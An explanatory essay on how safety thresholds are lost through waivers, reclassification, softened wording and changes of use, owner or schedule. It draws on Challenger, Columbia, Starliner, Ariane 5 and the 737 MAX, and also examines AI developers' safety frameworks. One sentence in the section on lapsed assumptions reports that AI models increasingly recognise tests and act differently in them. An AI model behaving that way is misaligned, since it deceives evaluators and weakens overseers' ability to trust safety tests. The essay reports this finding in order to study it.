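# How safety thresholds are kept or lost when systems are re-scoped, transferred or rushed

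## What a safety threshold is and how it can be lost

A safety threshold is a stated level of performance, risk or capability that determines whether a system may proceed or which protections it needs. Examples include the leak rate at which a valve fails inspection and the point at which an AI company promises to put a model under tighter security. Engineers, regulators and companies set these thresholds before anyone builds, uses or releases the system. The system may later get new uses, owners or deadlines, and the threshold can be lost when it does.

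Suppose a manufacturer sells a pump to a waterworks, and the contract requires the shaft seal to limit leakage. The threshold is the number in that requirement, 5 millilitres an hour at full pressure. The evidence is a 500-hour test with cold water, in which the seal leaked 2 millilitres an hour. The requirement's owner is the chief engineer of the waterworks, who knows why the number is 5 and is the only person who may excuse a pump from meeting it. *NPR 8715.3E*, a set of NASA safety rules, uses the term "approving authority" for such an owner.

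Ten years later, a fuel depot buys the pump second-hand and uses it to move petrol. The certificate still reads 5 millilitres, and the test report is still in the folder. But petrol makes some rubbers swell, so a test with water is weak evidence of how the seal will behave with petrol. And 5 millilitres of petrol an hour beside an electric motor is a fire hazard, whereas the same amount of water only made the floor damp. Although both documents are unchanged, the evidence no longer supports the threshold, and a leak within the threshold is no longer safe.

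That sale involved both re-scoping and transfer. Re-scoping means changing a system's purpose or operating conditions after its safety assessment. Transfer means moving responsibility for the system to another organisation, office or regulator. The depot can respond with safeguards, which are measures that lower risk, such as a second seal or a vapour alarm. It would also benefit from a technical authority, a person or office that owns the safety requirement and is independent of the budget and the schedule. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* bases this independence on the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

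### Six ways a threshold stops binding

The most visible way to lose a threshold is through waivers. A waiver is a recorded decision by an authorised person to excuse a system from a requirement in a given case. Suppose the depot sets a stricter limit for petrol, 1 millilitre an hour. The pump's seal leaks 2 millilitres an hour, and the new part is three weeks away. The depot's engineer signs a waiver that lets the pump run until then, with extra ventilation. The threshold survives because it still applies to every other pump and will apply to this one again when the waiver ends. Problems start when waivers accumulate, as they did in the Space Shuttle programme despite NASA's formal rules for granting them.

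Reclassification moves a hazard, defect or system into another category, so that different requirements apply. For example, if a depot relabels a leak from "safety defect" to "maintenance item", a foreman can then close the ticket. Sometimes the new label is correct. NASA guards against relabeling for convenience by judging decisions by their effect. Under its risk management rules, *NPR 8000.4C*, a waiver or a reset requirement that affects safety counts as accepting a risk, even if the project's paperwork never lists it that way.

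Softer wording is harder to spot. NASA's systems engineering handbook uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals, so changing one word can turn a requirement into a goal. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces such edits through successive versions of AI developers' safety policies. One policy said that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate) "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning after testers have tried to break the system. The later version says safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Edits can also remove numbers. Google DeepMind once described its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version says "from historical rates", which gives neither a multiple nor a baseline period. A commitment can also weaken while its verb stays the same. Besides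 the strength of the obligation and the threshold itself, Zhu examines the commitment's scope, who carries it out, who learns the result and what follows from it.

A requirement can vanish when one document replaces another. For example, if the waterworks merges with its neighbour and a committee writes a joint manual, the committee may leave out the leak limit. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010) sets out a remedy in which the senior organisation lists every "shall" and marks whether it applies directly, does not apply, or applies indirectly because somebody else will impose it. The junior organisation then shows where its own documents implement each applicable requirement. The indirect entries deserve the most suspicion, because two offices can each assume that the other will impose the requirement. Sometimes the commitment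 survives elsewhere. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved security-audit commitments from its safety policy to a separate compliance document, and Zhu found that the company's account of the revision did not connect the two.

A deadline can also fail simply because nobody acts when it passes. In the earlier example, the seal was due in three weeks. If the part is late and nobody stops the pump when the third week ends, the temporary exception becomes permanent without a second signature.

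Finally, a threshold can stay on paper after its assumptions cease to hold, as with the water pump full of petrol. The NASA handbook distinguishes verification ("Did I build the product right?") from validation ("Am I building the right product?"). The pump at the depot would pass verification because it meets its old specification, but it would fail validation because it is the wrong pump for petrol. The assumptions behind an AI model's threshold can fail even if the model never changes hands. Developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will behave the same way in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models increasingly recognise tests as tests and act differently in them. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than it used to be, even though the pass mark is the same.

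### Changes of use, owner and schedule

A change of use mostly undermines the assumptions behind the safety evidence. The evidence remains true of the old conditions, but people are less likely to ask for more when the depot already has a certificate, a test report and a pump that runs. ASEMS Online's *Risk Acceptance* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for project teams, warns that later modifications can invalidate an earlier decision to accept a risk, so a team needs to see how each change affects each hazard.

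When a system changes owner, the reasons for its safety thresholds tend to get lost. The new organisation inherits the number 5, but the engineer who knew why it was 5 stays behind or retires. The new owner may then defend the number rigidly or discard it as outdated, with no good way of telling which is right. To prevent this, the NASA handbook recommends recording the rationale for every requirement, and its assumptions, when the requirement is written. Transfers also make it unclear who is responsible for checking, because each side assumes the other is doing it. For contracted work, NASA addresses this by holding the organisation that commissions a system accountable for overseeing how its supplier manages risk.

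Schedule pressure affects decisions because tests tend to come late in a project, when little time is left, and because managers can put a date and a price on a delay but only a probability on an accident. This makes waivers, lapsed deadlines and cancelled tests more likely. Cancelling a test changes the threshold, even if it seems only to save time, because it removes the evidence the test was going to supply. NASA treats the cancellation of a promised test as a proposal to waive or reset the requirement, with the same formality. These pairings are not strict, since a rushed project can also reword a rule and a new regulator can grant waivers freely.

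### Residual risk and the record of its acceptance

No safeguard removes all danger, and the risk that remains after a team has applied its protections is called residual risk. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Risk acceptance*, which gives guidance on robots and autonomous systems, states that the approving bodies have to accept this risk before a system operates.

NASA describes a risk by its scenario, likelihood and consequence. For the depot, the scenario is a leak that reaches the motor unnoticed. If the seals fail in one year out of 100 and the vapour alarm misses one leak in 50, an unnoticed leak should happen about once in 5,000 years (1/100 × 1/50). This assumes the two failures are independent. If petrol vapour slowly ruins both the seals and the alarm's sensor, unnoticed leaks could be far more frequent, and a change of fuel could cause this even if nobody changes the calculation.

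Risk acceptance is a signed decision by a named authority to operate with a known risk. Under the British guidance, the project must have done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, and the risk must now be either broadly acceptable, or tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Greater risks usually require a more senior signatory. The US military sets the rank using a matrix of severity against probability, while a NASA project passes the decision upwards once a risk exceeds limits agreed in advance. NASA also requires two separate signatures for an exception. The safety authority confirms that it is within policy, and a manager senior to the person who requested it takes responsibility for the outcome. If the risk falls on astronauts or pilots, their official spokesperson and their chain of command must also consent.

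A useful record of acceptance has five parts. For the fuel pump they might read as follows.

| Part | Entry for the fuel pump | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Petrol escapes past both seals and the motor ignites it | Nobody can tell which danger the signature covers |
| Evidence | Seal test with petrol, alarm test, the 1-in-5,000 estimate and its assumption of independence | A later reader cannot check whether the reasoning still holds |
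| Signatory | Depot director, with the technical authority's agreement | No one has to answer for the decision |
| Conditions | Petrol only, alarm working, ventilation on | Staff carry the acceptance over to uses it never covered |
| Expiry | 30 June, or any change of fuel if that comes sooner | The exception becomes the normal state |

Real forms come close to this. NASA requires one that records the manager's decision, its technical basis, the agreement of the technical authorities and, where people are at risk, the agreement of the managers responsible for them. Each unit must also set an interval for reviewing the assumptions behind its acceptances. The waiver form of DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency, has spaces for the alternatives, the effect of a refusal, any restrictions and an expiry date. The applicant must also state whether the request is a renewal, which is useful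 because a fifth renewal should worry a reader more than a first request.

### If-then commitments in AI

AI developers have put many of the same parts into safety frameworks, a newer kind of published policy that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

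Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise. In Karnofsky's (2024) general form, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary. X is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, X is the ability to give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Y is tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that one attraction of this form is that people can adopt it without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent.

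A developer sets a threshold by starting from a route to catastrophe, such as a small group making a pathogen, and working out what a model would have to be able to do to make it possible. Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability and compare it with the threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer adds the safeguards, analyses the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead. If the safeguards fall short, many frameworks call for a halt. METR found conditions for stopping deployment in nine of the twelve and for stopping development in eight. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework allowed release with protections at moderate risk, ruled out release at high risk and called for an end to development at critical risk.

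Unlike a pump that exceeds its leak limit, a model that crosses a capability threshold may be excellent. Crossing the threshold changes only what its developer is obliged to do. The threshold is therefore likely to constrain the developer just when the model has become most valuable. Even so, developers have sometimes interpreted thresholds strictly. In 2025, several applied heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

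Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds because the science is young and needs flexibility. That is a fair reason, but it is also easier to argue that a model has not crossed a qualitative threshold. Some companies measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that from models and other technologies already available, so a competitor's release can move their thresholds. The report also found no established mechanism, as of February 2026, for checking a developer's risk acceptance before release. The law does impose some limits. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the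 model has not reached.

### When a threshold deserves to be lowered

Lowering a threshold means making it less demanding, whichever way the number moves, and it can be the right thing to do. Suppose the waterworks took its limit of 5 millilitres from the catalogue of a smaller pump. To stay under it, crews replace the seals every month, and each replacement means opening a pressurised line, the most dangerous job on the site. If new tests show that the floor drain can easily handle 15 millilitres, raising the limit to 15 would make the waterworks safer. The NASA handbook includes a check for this, in which the writer of a requirement considers whether its tolerances are "overly tight" and what the worst result of doubling or tripling them would be.

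A better test of a change than its direction is whether it was deliberate, reasoned, recorded and made by someone entitled to make it. Direction alone does not settle whether the change was a good one.

The waterworks' new limit can meet these conditions. The limit that dropped out of the merged manual and the petrol in the water pump both fail the "deliberate" condition, because nobody in either case decided anything about a threshold. "Reasoned" requires a reason that addresses the hazard. Under the British guidance, a project's budget limits do not justify accepting a risk, but military need may sometimes expose people to dangers no civilian operator would tolerate, provided that someone of the appropriate seniority makes the decision. "Recorded" means that someone who was not present for the decision can find the old limit, the new limit and the reason for the change. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*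 places the entitlement to decide with the organisations that originally agreed to the requirement, because they best understand why it exists.

This test covers how people make a decision and cannot guarantee that the decision is right. An engineer who is entitled to change a limit can write down careful reasons and still be wrong, and a forgotten limit may never have mattered. The test is also easier to pass in some settings. An AI company that writes its own safety framework is normally entitled to rewrite it, so the test then depends almost entirely on the reasons and the record.

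## The Space Shuttle: waivers that became routine

NASA lost two Space Shuttles, Challenger on 28 January 1986 and Columbia on 1 February 2003, and seven people died in each accident. Hot gas leaking past rubber seals in a booster destroyed Challenger. A piece of insulating foam punched a hole in Columbia's wing during launch, and the orbiter broke apart during re-entry. NASA had written requirements against both faults before the Shuttle first flew, but managers reviewed the faults as they recurred on many flights and kept launching.

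### A joint with two seals, or one

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Where two cases met, a lip on one slid into a slot on the other, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap, with putty in front of them to keep off the heat. The second ring was a backup for the first. According to the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, and no damage to them was acceptable.

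In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a case with water to one and a half times its working pressure. The joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, although the design analysis had predicted it would close. An open joint can leave the second O-ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. His branch chief sent memos up the management chain in 1978 and 1979, but the Commission found no reply to them.

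NASA grades parts by what happens if they fail. In November 1980 it listed the joint as Criticality 1R, the grade for parts whose total failure could kill the crew but which have a backup. But NASA wrote in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of the maximum. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's management concluded that the second ring stopped working beyond that point, and on 17 December Marshall changed the grade to Criticality 1, which meant the joint was a single point of failure.

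This reclassification made the record more accurate, but it also put the booster in breach of a 1977 programme requirement that nearly every subsystem be at least "fail-safe", meaning able to suffer one failure and still end the mission successfully. NASA could redesign the joint or waive the requirement. L. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials later told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied this and said that everyone considered the boosters one of the least worrisome parts of the programme.

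The waiver was deliberate and on record, and Weeks had the authority to sign it, but its reasoning was weak. Thiokol's case for flying on a single seal included a test result that supposedly showed the second seal staying in place. Glynn Lunney, who ran the Shuttle programme and had approved the waiver before it reached Weeks, testified that he expected two working seals unless the parts happened to fit together badly. The waiver contains no such qualification. It gave up the backup seal, but managers kept counting on it. Some tracking documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

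### From no erosion to 0.090 inches

Meanwhile the rings were burning. The table gives the main findings from recovered boosters, in the order in which the flights took place.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches burned off a first ring | Not mentioned at headquarters' review of the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Burns on two first rings, one of them 0.03 to 0.05 inches deep | Fly, because a ring can lose at most 0.090 inches and still seals with 0.095 gone |
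| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas past the first ring in several joints, and heat on a second ring for the first time | Thiokol calls the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches off a first ring that never sealed, and 0.032 off the second | A launch constraint, which Marshall then waives for each flight |

The 1984 decision raised the limit on ring erosion from zero to 0.090 inches. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most that much, and in a laboratory test a ring held pressure with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 per cent. The calculation assumed that the ring had sealed. In April 1985 a ring failed to seal and lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because the survival of one flight was taken as a reason to lower the standard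 a little for the next.

Some of the damage came from a safety check. Technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the rubber rings. At higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later reached the rings through them. In the joint at the booster's nozzle, 12 per cent of flights had shown ring damage when the test used 50 pounds per square inch, compared with 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because the putty could mask a bad seal when the pressure was lower.

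Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded to the April 1985 damage by placing a launch constraint on the Shuttle that July. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stood until somebody had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next vehicle. Mulloy treated the constraint as a duty to discuss the problem at each flight readiness review, the series of meetings at which managers clear a Shuttle for launch. He waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston, which apparently never learned of this one.

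The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was one of those between the cases. At a hearing, the astronaut and physicist Sally Ride told Mulloy that if the prediction for the nozzle joint had proved worthless, the similar prediction for the case joints should at least have been suspect. Mulloy answered that a weak leak test had let a bad nozzle seal through, and that the case joints already had the stronger test.

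By December 1985 Marshall wanted its old problems closed. Thiokol asked for the O-ring problem to be closed, although the redesign was unfinished. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 somebody at Marshall marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it the launch constraint did not come up at Challenger's review. Challenger flew five days after the entry, with no record of a waiver.

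### What the managers knew on the eve of launch

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers warned that the next morning's cold could stop the rings from sealing. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts how company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay.

Mulloy knew most of the record. He had imposed the constraint and waived it, and at a review at Marshall in February 1985 he had presented Thiokol's view that cold made leaks more likely. Since August 1985 Marshall had also had the results of Thiokol's bench tests on how quickly the rubber springs back. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second, and the joint temperature at Challenger's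 launch was 31°F.

Nobody had told Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, or Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, about Thiokol's concern over cold, either that night or after the January 1985 flight. Headquarters received only a one-page version of the 18-page analysis of that flight. It left out temperature and justified flying partly by redundancy, which NASA had officially given up two years earlier. But on 19 August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every case of erosion and advised that flying was safe. The Commission judged that the history of erosion alone called for corrective action before the next flight.

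The managers that night also made the wrong comparison. They considered only flights with damaged rings, which had happened at anything from 53 to 75°F, and saw no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, the record shows ring damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. Nobody could have calculated the odds for Challenger from these figures, because four flights are few and none was anywhere near as cold as 31°F. But the figures did show that previous experience gave no support for launching.

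### Foam becomes a repair job

The 1977 requirement for backups exempted the heat shield. The orbiter's safety therefore depended heavily on nothing hitting it hard, and NASA's design requirements did not allow the external fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the orbiter. The tank failed this requirement from the beginning. After the first Shuttle flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's heat-shield tiles.

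The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report described how managers came to regard foam strikes as a "turnaround" problem, to be handled by patching tiles between flights. Every safe landing seemed to confirm this view, but the landings were evidence only about past strikes. NASA did not fully understand why foam came off, so it had little basis for predicting how large the next piece would be or where it would hit.

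In October 2002, on flight STS-112, foam broke off a ramp near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank and dented one of the boosters. The group that studied launch film wanted managers to declare an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve the problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch. Every earlier known foam loss from that spot had been classified this way. Managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause, due after the next flight. They later moved the due date past Columbia's launch as well.

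NASA was then trying to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. The station was over budget, and the agency had staked its credibility with the White House and Congress on meeting that date. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline artificial and found that it encouraged managers to keep flying after the October strike. Classifying the strike as an anomaly might have delayed several flights. The board did not show that anyone chose the milder label to protect the date, and it thought the pressure had worked more subtly.

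Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. According to a NASA teaching case (2013), a piece of foam up to 27 inches long came off the ramp 81.7 seconds later and struck the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers, who already thought of foam as a repair issue, did not pursue them. The engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe, although normally those who say it is safe must prove it.

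By that time waivers were routine. The Shuttle had 4,222 parts in the two highest criticality grades, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a pattern of acceptance that "tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification".

### Vaughan's explanation, and an objection to it

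The best-known explanation of Challenger comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan had set out to find misconduct and picked the three most controversial rule violations to study. She found that they were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The waivers, for example, were a procedure that the rules provided, although to the Commission they looked like a way around the rules.

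She found instead a pattern she named the normalisation of deviance. A group gets an unexpected result, analyses it, finds a reason to accept it, and then judges the next result against that one. No step feels like a gamble to the people taking it. Her other main idea, structural secrecy, is that an organisation's layers and specialisms can keep people from grasping what their colleagues know, even if nobody is hiding anything. The 18 pages that became one are an example. Reporting rules can have the same effect. The Rogers Commission noted that before 1983 Marshall had to report all problems and trends with flight-critical hardware to Houston. NASA then reduced that requirement.

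A serious objection to this account is that it makes the accident sound more innocent than it was. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry in 1986, put less weight on poor communication and blamed years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractor. A good deal of evidence in the record supports the committee. Neither Ray nor Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol ever accepted the joint as normal, and Boisjoly warned his management in July 1985 that a failure would mean "loss of human life". Headquarters had the erosion history three weeks later. Some of what happened also broke the rules, including Marshall's failure to tell Houston about the launch constraint.

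Vaughan's defenders can reply that these warnings stand out from the mass of other engineering documents only in hindsight, and that several of the worried engineers had helped to write the justifications for flying. That seems right about 1984, when the calculations still matched the damage, but it is less persuasive about the summer of 1985. Mulloy told the Commission that the April damage was something "we certainly did not understand", and he had the power to stop the boosters from flying. Normalisation helps to explain why he did not use it, but he still had to decide whether to let them fly.

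If the trouble was bad judgement, NASA needed better managers, but if ordinary, competent managers would also have come to accept the same risks, it needed someone outside the programme who could refuse waivers. The Columbia board took the second view and recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and all waivers to them.

### Who can waive a requirement now

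NASA's current rules grew out of that recommendation. They require a project that wants relief from a requirement to ask the organisation responsible for it. Engineering, safety and health each have their own technical authorities, who report up to headquarters outside the programme's chain of command. A booster manager today could not impose a safety constraint and then waive it six times without involving anyone outside his project.

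The project must also tell the next level of management that it has asked for relief. The higher manager does not have to approve each request, but the notice gives that manager a chance to object early and to see when one project keeps asking. Houston never received this kind of notice in 1985.

The responsible manager still accepts the risk, but the technical authority must also agree, so the person who has to meet the launch date cannot decide alone whether the requirement matters. An engineer who disagrees can file a formal dissent, which may go as high as the NASA Administrator.

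### Starliner

These rules were in force when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the capsule could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of them, and Starliner docked.

Tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, and thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and mischaracterised their severity, according to the investigation report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). NASA decided to accept the risk, as its rules require, but it relied on a description that understated the hazard. Weeks's 1983 waiver had a similar defect.

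Another requirement went unmet without anyone requesting a waiver. Starliner's propulsion system had to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit after any two failures, but its design had lacked that ability since early development. Nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the crewed launch (SpaceQ, 2026), and a waiver process can't address a breach that nobody has noticed. NASA was buying a transport service under a commercial contract, and the investigators listed the agency's "hands-off" approach among the root causes. NASA's Office of Inspector General adds, in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, that the agency was overconfident in Boeing and did not use its limited right to see the company's simulator data.

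Schedule and programme goals affected decisions here too. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, a planned launch date was no more than six months away. NASA (2026) admitted that its wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. While the crew waited in orbit, some staff felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. In 2003, Columbia's engineers had also been left to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

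NASA also did not declare a mishap when the thrusters failed. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel found that this left staff confused about who could make decisions and who was responsible for the risk, SpaceQ reported. According to the Inspector General, NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, partly because its reporting requirements were ambiguous. The category covers damage above $2 million and unexpected departures from controlled flight. As with the foam strike in 2002, the label determined which procedures would start.

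The outcome was still better than in 1986 or 2003. After weeks of argument, some of it shouted, NASA sent Starliner home empty in September 2024 and later brought the astronauts back on a SpaceX capsule. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent, leaving only one working for that axis of control. The capsule landed safely, so a crew would have survived, but if the last thruster had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. The rules had not stopped an unqualified propulsion system from carrying people up, but once the problem was obvious, the people who objected kept the crew off the return flight.

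Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, has since said that no crew will fly on Starliner until the causes of the failures are understood and corrected and the propulsion system is fully qualified. The next flight will carry cargo, and the Inspector General expects certification for crews in 2027 at the earliest. The safety panel has also asked for a requirement to declare a mishap or close call promptly, a request NASA published with the panel's annual report in February 2026.

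## Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX: old safety assessments applied to new uses

Engineers on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner carried over equipment and safety assumptions from earlier designs, and the documents appeared to be in order. The Shuttle's managers had signed waivers to fly hardware they knew did not meet its requirements, but no comparable waiver covered the faults that destroyed the first Ariane 5 and two 737 MAX aircraft. The rocket broke up on 4 June 1996 with nobody aboard. The 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

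### A number too large for its space

Ariane 5 flew normally for about 36 seconds after the command to start its main engine. The engine nozzles then swung to their limits, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the force of the air broke it apart. The heads of the European Space Agency and the French space agency immediately set up an independent inquiry, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the accident to software carried over from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

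The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. One of its routines aligned the unit before launch. To check its own precision, the routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal speed the unit sensed. The computer held this value as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can store very large values, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer.

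A signed 16-bit integer has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. Half are negative and one is zero, so the largest is 2^15 − 1, or 32,767. If the horizontal bias reached 32,768, the conversion would fail.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose, for illustration, that the bias rose in proportion to speed and peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4. That is less than a third of the 32,767 limit, a comfortable margin, but on Ariane 5 the bias would have reached 50,000 and overflowed. If the bias rose in proportion to speed, any Ariane 4 peak above about 6,553 (32,767 ÷ 5) would have been too high for Ariane 5.

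The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They analysed every operation that could fail and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a variable takes processing time, and the project had capped the computer's workload at 80 per cent, so they protected only four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they judged that these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds could not produce a value near the limit.

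The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. Partners at several levels of the contract had agreed to the decision, but the assumption behind it was recorded among so many documents that an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so anyone who checked the unit against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

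The routine did not need to be running. On Ariane 4 it continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that controllers could stop a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

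The rocket carried a second reference unit as a backup, with the same hardware and software. Both units were programmed to shut down after any software error. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit will probably still be working. But an overflow in one unit meant an overflow in the other. The backup stopped first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and steered hard to correct a deviation that had not happened. The fuel depot's calculation in the first section, which multiplied the chances of two independent failures, would not have been valid here because both units failed from the same cause.

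### Tests that omitted the new trajectory

The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have run that test on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals and rotating the unit on a turntable. The board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

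Simulations of the complete flight could also have revealed the fault. The project had planned to include the real reference units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because precise enough test signals were difficult to produce and partly because it believed the units were already fully qualified. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought the project had taken a definite risk in relying on separate qualification, or on previous use in Ariane 4, to show that the equipment suited the new rocket. After the accident, simulations with the actual software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

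The project had good reasons to reuse software from Ariane 4, since the unit had a good flight record and new software would have brought new errors. The board's recommendations make such reuse conditional. The board wanted engineers to include trajectory data in specifications, list the assumptions hidden in the code and check them against the limits of the equipment. It also wanted the documents that justify the code to get as much attention as the code itself. Finally, it wanted outside reviewers to judge whether the arguments are sound, because confirming that a check was done does not show that it was the right check.

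### How MCAS changed

Regulators first approved Boeing's 737 in 1967. For the MAX, its fourth generation, Boeing wanted larger and more efficient engines, but the aircraft sat too low for them to fit in the old position. Engineers mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air.

In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, pilots who pulled back on the control column felt its resistance slacken. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires a smooth response. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, without success, and then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board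 Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

During test flights, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the angle of attack is too high. Boeing therefore extended MCAS to low speeds and ordinary flight loads. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the first version had needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a high load on the aircraft, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. The extended version dropped the load signal because a slow approach to a stall does not put the aircraft under high load. It could also move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

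Two Boeing managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Boeing did not then re-evaluate the system or analyse how single or multiple failures would affect it, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

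The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators and NASA specialists, found the same gap in the documents sent to the FAA. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), states that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still described the milder system and did not describe the extension to low speed.

### Hazard ratings and the four-second pilot

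Aircraft engineers rate a malfunction by how serious its effects could be, and the rating determines how rare the malfunction must be. The table shows the usual scale and where MCAS fell on it. The first three entries for MCAS are Boeing's formal ratings, and the last comes from one of its simulator tests.

| Rating | Effect | Usual limit per flight hour | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | Fails to work when needed |
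| Major | Much smaller margin, or a heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Activates wrongly in ordinary flight |
| Hazardous | Very large loss of margin, possibly a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | Activates wrongly outside the normal range of flight |
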